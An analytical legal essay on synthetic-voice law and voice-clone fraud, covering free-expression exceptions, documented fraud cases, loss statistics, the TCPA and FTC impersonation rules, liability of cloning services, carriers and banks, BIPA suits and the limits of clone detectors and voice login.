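A right over the sound of a voice can also stop people from saying things they should be free to say. Comedians have long imitated politicians, and they may use a synthetic voice to make the same joke. Documentary makers also have an interest in imitating voices. In a 2021 film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, who had died three years earlier, the director used software to imitate Bourdain's voice reading words that Bourdain had written but never recorded.

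The replica laws protect free expression mainly through exceptions. Tennessee's act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the US Constitution protects them. NO FAKES has a similar list that includes documentaries, but a film can lose the protection if it gives the false impression that the person took part. The Danish draft allows satire and parody unless they amount to seriously harmful misinformation. New York's statute has no such list, but Oetken notes that it does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest.

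Exceptions work less well when a platform has to decide quickly. Under NO FAKES, a platform that ignored a valid notice would risk damages, while one that removed a lawful parody would usually lose very little. It would therefore have good reason to remove a clip before working out whether an exception applies. A politician who disliked a sketch could use a notice to get it removed, even if a court would later side with the comedian.

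Chance resemblance between voices is harder to solve with a list of exceptions. When Oetken dismissed the actors' trademark claim, he imagined a newcomer to the profession who happened to sound very much like Lehrman or Sage. Trademark law does not require intent, so on the actors' theory they could have sued her for using her own voice. Trademark rights can also pass to other people, and Oetken cited a case in which a society that owned Jacques Cousteau's rights sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

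Laws limited to digital replicas avoid part of this problem, because the newcomer's own speech is not computer-generated. The problem returns if she sells a clone of her voice, or if a patient with motor neurone disease has a voice model that happens to sound like a famous presenter. A court should reject a claim against either of them because neither has imitated anyone, but to prove this, they or their provider would need evidence of whose voice the model came from. A provider that deletes customers' recordings soon after training, as PatientDesk AI does, removes the most obvious evidence, though a recording of the customer's consent could serve instead.

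## Fraud with cloned voices and who answers for it

Biometric and likeness laws give their main rights to the person whose voice was copied. The person who loses money is usually the one who answered the call, and they usually have to rely on other laws. Likeness laws also deal mostly with people who publish or sell someone's voice, while a fraudster may need it for only one phone call.

### How good the evidence of cloning is

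In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. He sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the Wall Street Journal that the caller had used software to imitate the boss. The public evidence that software was used is weak, because it consists mainly of the victim's memory that he recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, which a good human mimic could also have copied.

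The fraud against the engineering company Arup is better documented. Its Hong Kong office lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in early 2024. A finance employee joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Hong Kong police concluded that the other participants were fakes made from existing footage, and Arup later confirmed that the fraud involved fake voices and images. Because the employee could also see his supposed colleagues, the case doesn't show whether a cloned voice alone would have been enough.

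In February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff asked wealthy business people for money they said would free kidnapped journalists. The callers apparently used a clone of Crosetto's voice. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages while posing as senior US officials. In July a State Department cable described someone who had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. The aim was probably to get access to information or accounts rather than money. Voicemails are better evidence than most fraud victims have, because experts can analyse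 them afterwards.

Fake family-emergency calls are rarely recorded. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, Florida, handed a courier $15,000 in cash after a crying woman phoned to say she had caused a car accident. Brightwell was sure the voice was her daughter's, and she may be right that it was cloned. But this kind of fraud is much older than voice cloning, and a frightened parent can mistake a sobbing stranger for her child.

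Listening experiments also suggest treating such impressions with caution. Barrington and colleagues' listeners usually took a clone for the real speaker, but they also mistook many real voices for artificial ones. In a study by Mai and colleagues (2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin and recognised the synthetic speech 73% of the time. Training helped only slightly. A mother might do better with her daughter's voice, but the participants knew some clips were fake, and someone answering the phone usually has no such warning.

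### What the loss figures count

No official US figure isolates losses from cloned voices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mention AI, and the FTC counts imposter scams of every kind.

| Category, 2025 | Reports | Reported losses | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893 million | Text, images and video as well as voices |
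| FBI, investment fraud mentioning AI | 4,356 | $632 million | Fake celebrity endorsements and automated chats, among others |
| FBI, business email compromise mentioning AI | 135 | $30 million | Fake emails from executives as well as cloned voices |
| FBI, "distress" scams | Not given | Over $5 million | Callers posing as a relative or friend in trouble |
| FTC, imposter scams | Over 1 million | $3.5 billion | All impersonation, with or without AI |

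The distress category is the closest to the call Brightwell received. Its $5 million in losses is about 0.02% of the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI, which does not say how many of the callers used a cloned voice. In the business category, Arup, the largest known case, lost nearly as much in early 2024 as all American businesses together reported for 2025.

These figures could be much too low. The FBI notes that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, and takes the gap between that and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap could also mean that most of those frauds didn't use AI. Many victims also never report a fraud. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with just over $12 billion reported.

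Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI has no AI figures for people aged 60 and over for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to measure yet. In 2025 this group filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but reported 39% of the losses.

### The Biden robocall

The legal consequences are clearest in a case where the caller didn't ask for money. On January 21, 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded message in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Fortune (2024). Both men spoke publicly about the recording, so nobody had to infer from the sound that the voice was artificial.

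A jury nevertheless acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He had admitted orchestrating the calls but said he meant them as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers also argued that the primary was a straw poll the national party had not sanctioned.

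The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had more success and fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the agency relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, not the law about robocalls. Kramer's calls had displayed the phone number of a local Democrat, Kathy Sullivan. The fine therefore depended on the false number, so he could have faced it even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

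According to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024), Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corporation to route the calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo gave the calls the highest level of caller ID attestation, a digital assurance to other carriers that the caller has the right to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million (WBUR, 2024). CyberScoop reports that Lingo also had to draw up a compliance plan and hire a senior manager who understood the attestation system.

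Three voters and the League of Women Voters sued Kramer and the three companies. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire lists claims under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and New Hampshire's election laws. Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, says that two of the companies tried and failed to have the case dismissed and that all three then settled. Kramer didn't respond to the suit. The League of Women Voters reports that the court entered judgment against him on all four claims, awarded damages to the three voters and permanently banned him from running similar campaigns.

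No cloning service was a defendant. The magician said he had made the recording with ElevenLabs, and the company reportedly suspended the account responsible.

### One call to Nora's mother

Suppose a fraudster uses a cloning service to copy Nora's voice from her podcast, then phones her mother in Illinois. The voice says Nora has been arrested. An accomplice who claims to be a court official takes over, and Nora's mother transfers $15,000 from her bank account.

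| | What Nora's mother could claim | What Nora could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Her $15,000, plus $500 to $1,500 for a violation of the robocall law | At least $1,000 under BIPA, if he made a voiceprint |
| Cloning service | Unsettled | At least $1,000 under BIPA, if it made a voiceprint without her release |
| Telephone carrier | Usually nothing, unless it was closely involved | Probably nothing |
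| Bank | Usually nothing, because she made the transfer herself | Nothing, unless someone also used the clone to take money from her account |

The fraudster has committed wire fraud, a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, and a court can order him to repay the money. Prosecutors can charge him without a special law about AI, but they have to find him first. If he is abroad, even the FTC finds evidence difficult and expensive to obtain. The FTC also told Congress that the threat of a civil suit won't always deter people who are willing to commit crimes.

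### The robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024), issued less than three weeks after the Biden calls, confirmed that the phrase covers cloned voices. A caller who uses one needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption. The message must also begin by identifying who is responsible for it.

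The TCPA doesn't require consent from the person whose voice the caller copied. If Nora's mother had agreed to automated calls from a furniture shop, the shop could phone her in Nora's voice without breaking the consent rule. Nora would have to object under another law.

Tifft (2025), in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, gives the damages as $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. Damages set per violation suit a campaign of thousands of nuisance calls much better than one call that costs somebody $15,000.

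The ruling is also less clear about live conversations. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because "a person is not speaking" the messages. With voice conversion, a person does speak, and software changes how their voice sounds. Another passage covers technology that makes it "appear as though that person is speaking on the call", which fits voice conversion better. A court would have to choose between a narrow reading of the first passage and a broad reading of the second.

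Courts may not follow the FCC's AI ruling. In McLaughlin v. McKesson (2025), the US Supreme Court held that trial judges are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to dispute whether the generated voice of a real person is "artificial". According to JD Supra, a federal appeals court has already rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for some telemarketing calls. ZwillGen's *The Rest is Still Unwritten* (2026) describes further splits. The AI ruling seems safer than the written-consent rule because it stays close to the statute's words. Most people would call a computer-generated voice artificial, whoever it sounds like, and the Ninth Circuit described the term similarly in 2023.

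### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* prohibits people from falsely posing as a government body, a business, or an officer of either, including ordinary employees and agents. A caller who imitates a company's finance director would break the rule, and so would the accomplice who claimed to be a court official. But the rule doesn't cover the imitation of Nora, because her mother thought she was talking to her daughter, not to someone representing a business or government body.

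In 2024 the FTC proposed to close this gap by prohibiting the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed holding companies liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation. This second change could have applied to voice-cloning services. In December the FTC announced in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) that it would not proceed with the second change "at this time". It kept the proposal on individuals under consideration and scheduled a hearing. As of June 16, 2026, the rules in the eCFR's *Title 16* contained neither change.

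Technology companies and trade groups had objected mainly to the provision on tools, which they argued would discourage useful products and force them to police customers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group SIIA supported the ban on impersonating individuals, so industry opposition doesn't explain why that part has stalled.

The rule wouldn't give Nora's mother a right to sue anyway, because the FTC enforces it. She might receive money if the agency recovered some from the people who defrauded her. By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. The cases it listed involved supposed tax offices, insurers and debt collectors.

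### Whether the cloning service is liable

No court is known to have held a voice-cloning service liable for fraud that a customer committed with a clone. The suits against Lovo and ElevenLabs concerned the rights of the people whose voices the companies allegedly copied, not whether a company must compensate someone who believed a fake call.

Nora's mother could argue that the service was negligent because it let a stranger who had only ticked a box clone Nora's voice. The Consumer Reports assessment would help her show that stronger checks existed. But courts are often reluctant to hold a business responsible for a customer's crime, and the service had no relationship with her. She would also need to prove which service the fraudster used, which may be impossible if nobody recorded the call. If he ran an open model on his own computer, there would be no service to sue.

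A cloning service might also claim protection under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. The group TechFreedom raised this possibility in its comments to the FTC. The defence looks weaker for a cloning service than for a website that hosts a customer's recording, because the service's own model generates the speech. But the customer writes the words and supplies the voice, so a court could still accept the defence.

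The FTC has some power here even without the abandoned provision. When it proposed the provision, the agency said existing law already prohibits companies from providing the means for deceptive impersonation. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that this prohibition applies only to a company that passes on a false representation, and that none of the reports the FTC had gathered described such a company. A service that only generates what a customer types would rely heavily on that distinction.

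In 2025 the payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had helped foreign tech-support fraudsters take payments from Americans. The settlement suggests how the agency might treat a cloning service that kept serving customers it knew to be criminals, but it is a poor precedent for acting against a service that one fraudster used once.

### The carrier, the bank and the person whose voice it was

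A carrier has to verify caller ID information and cooperate in tracing illegal calls. The FCC can fine a carrier that fails to do so, but the government keeps the fine. Nora's mother could sue a carrier under the TCPA only if a court could find that it was involved closely enough to have helped make the call. A carrier that passed on one ordinary-looking call would have a good defence.

Nora's mother's claim against the bank depends on who moved the money. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires banks to refund many unauthorised transfers from consumers' accounts, but it generally treats a payment a customer makes herself as authorised, even if someone tricked her into it. The act also excludes most wire transfers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving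 banks splitting the cost. The British rule protects people like her without requiring anyone to prove that the voice was cloned.

BIPA gives Nora's mother almost nothing for the $15,000 she lost, because a plaintiff has to be "aggrieved" by a violation of the act, and nobody collected her biometric data. Nora might collect $1,000 if she could show that the service made a voiceprint from her podcast. She would not need to have lost money, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) that a person whose own rights under BIPA are violated can sue even if she has suffered no other harm.

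Nora's own claim isn't certain to succeed either. The service might have computed an embedding from the clip and deleted it seconds later, without knowing whose voice it was. It would then argue, as Meta did in Zellmer, that it could not have identified anyone.

The GDPR might help the mother more if this had happened in Europe. Article 82 allows "any person" who suffers damage from an infringement to claim compensation, so she could plausibly argue that it covers someone whose own data the company never handled. That right is not established, and a recital explaining the article refers to the people the data is about. She would also have to show that the unlawful processing caused her loss.

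### The suit over Walmart's customer calls

Companies that try to stop such fraud can create a privacy problem, because they have to measure Nora's voice to check whether a caller is really her. On August 4, 2026, Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas sued Walmart in federal court in Illinois over calls they had made to its stores. According to TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026), they allege that an AI system measures each caller's pitch, cadence, tone and frequencies, turns the measurements into a template that could identify the caller later, and tracks callers' emotions.

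Callers to Walmart hear a message that their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs object that Walmart doesn't explain what the other purposes are or who receives the data (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). If Walmart did make voiceprints, the message would be a weak defence under BIPA for much the same reasons as Zoom's pop-up notice, and also because it is spoken rather than written.

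It is less clear whether Walmart made voiceprints of these callers. Walmart acknowledges in its privacy policy that it collects "biometric information such as voiceprints" when customers ask for help, which is unusually direct evidence. But a policy can cover many services, and the plaintiffs still have to show what the software did with their calls. Software that only estimates whether a caller is angry might not keep anything that could identify them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1622* describes a similar proposed class action by another caller, Amber Smith.

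Krupke called three times between February 2025 and May 2026. Under the 2024 amendment she would probably have one claim for collection rather than three.

### Exceptions for security and fraud prevention

BIPA has no exception for fraud prevention, so a retailer that checks an Illinois customer's voice to prevent fraud needs a written release. A bank can use the same software for this purpose without a release because BIPA exempts financial institutions.

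Other states are more permissive. Texas exempts voiceprints that financial institutions keep, and since January 2026 it has also exempted AI systems that companies develop or use to prevent fraud and identity theft. Washington's 2017 biometric law doesn't require notice or consent for a "security purpose", which includes preventing fraud. In Europe, the GDPR's recitals recognise fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but a legitimate interest is only an ordinary legal basis, not an exception under Article 9.

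There is a reasonable case for adding a fraud-prevention exception to BIPA, because a caller impersonating a customer is unlikely to sign a release and the real customer isn't on the line to sign one. But an exception for anything a company labels "fraud prevention" would remove much of the law's protection, since most customer service departments could use that label. A narrower exception could allow a company to check a voice during a call if it deleted the measurement afterwards and used it for nothing else. The company would still need a stored sample to recognise a returning customer, but it can ask for consent when the customer provides that sample.

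### Detecting clones without identifying anyone

Clone detectors look for signs that software generated the audio and don't have to compare the caller with a known person, so a company may not need to know whose voice it is. If the detector discards its measurements immediately, the company has a much better argument that it never had a voiceprint. A detector built on speaker embeddings could still lead to the dispute in Delgado over what the data could reveal.

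Detectors are not reliable enough to establish on their own whether a recording is fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested open detectors on fakes that had circulated online. For audio, they scored about 48% lower on a standard measure of telling real from fake than they had on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors did better.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 calls a day and ten of them use cloned voices. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices would flag about 1,009 calls, of which only nine would be clones. The bank could respond to an alarm by asking the caller another question, but freezing an account because of an alarm alone would be foolish.

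Some callers who use synthetic voices are genuine customers. A woman who can no longer speak because of motor neurone disease may phone her bank using a model of her own voice. A detector would correctly classify the speech as artificial, but if the bank hung up for that reason, it would be refusing her service.

### How far banks can trust voice login

Journalists have shown that cloned voices can defeat voice login. In 2023 a Vice reporter used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, and in 2024 a BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax. The tests show that the voice check added little security against someone who already had the other account information. Because both reporters had that information, the tests don't show that a stranger could empty an account with only a podcast clip of the owner's voice.

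Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication and that it was crazy for banks to keep accepting it for large transfers. Santander had defended its system after the BBC test, saying that it had seen no fraud through voice login and that the method was safer than security questions. Both could be right, because fraudsters can often buy or guess the answers to security questions. A voice check may be safer than those questions and still be too weak to authorise a large payment.

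If someone used a clone to take money from Nora's account, she would be in a better position than her mother. Because she didn't make the transfer, the bank would usually have to refund her, although the federal act excludes some transfers that customers request by phone. A bank that relies on voice login therefore bears much of the risk. It can reduce that risk by treating a matching voice as one sign among several and confirming large payments without a voiceprint, either through its app or by calling the customer back on a number it already has.
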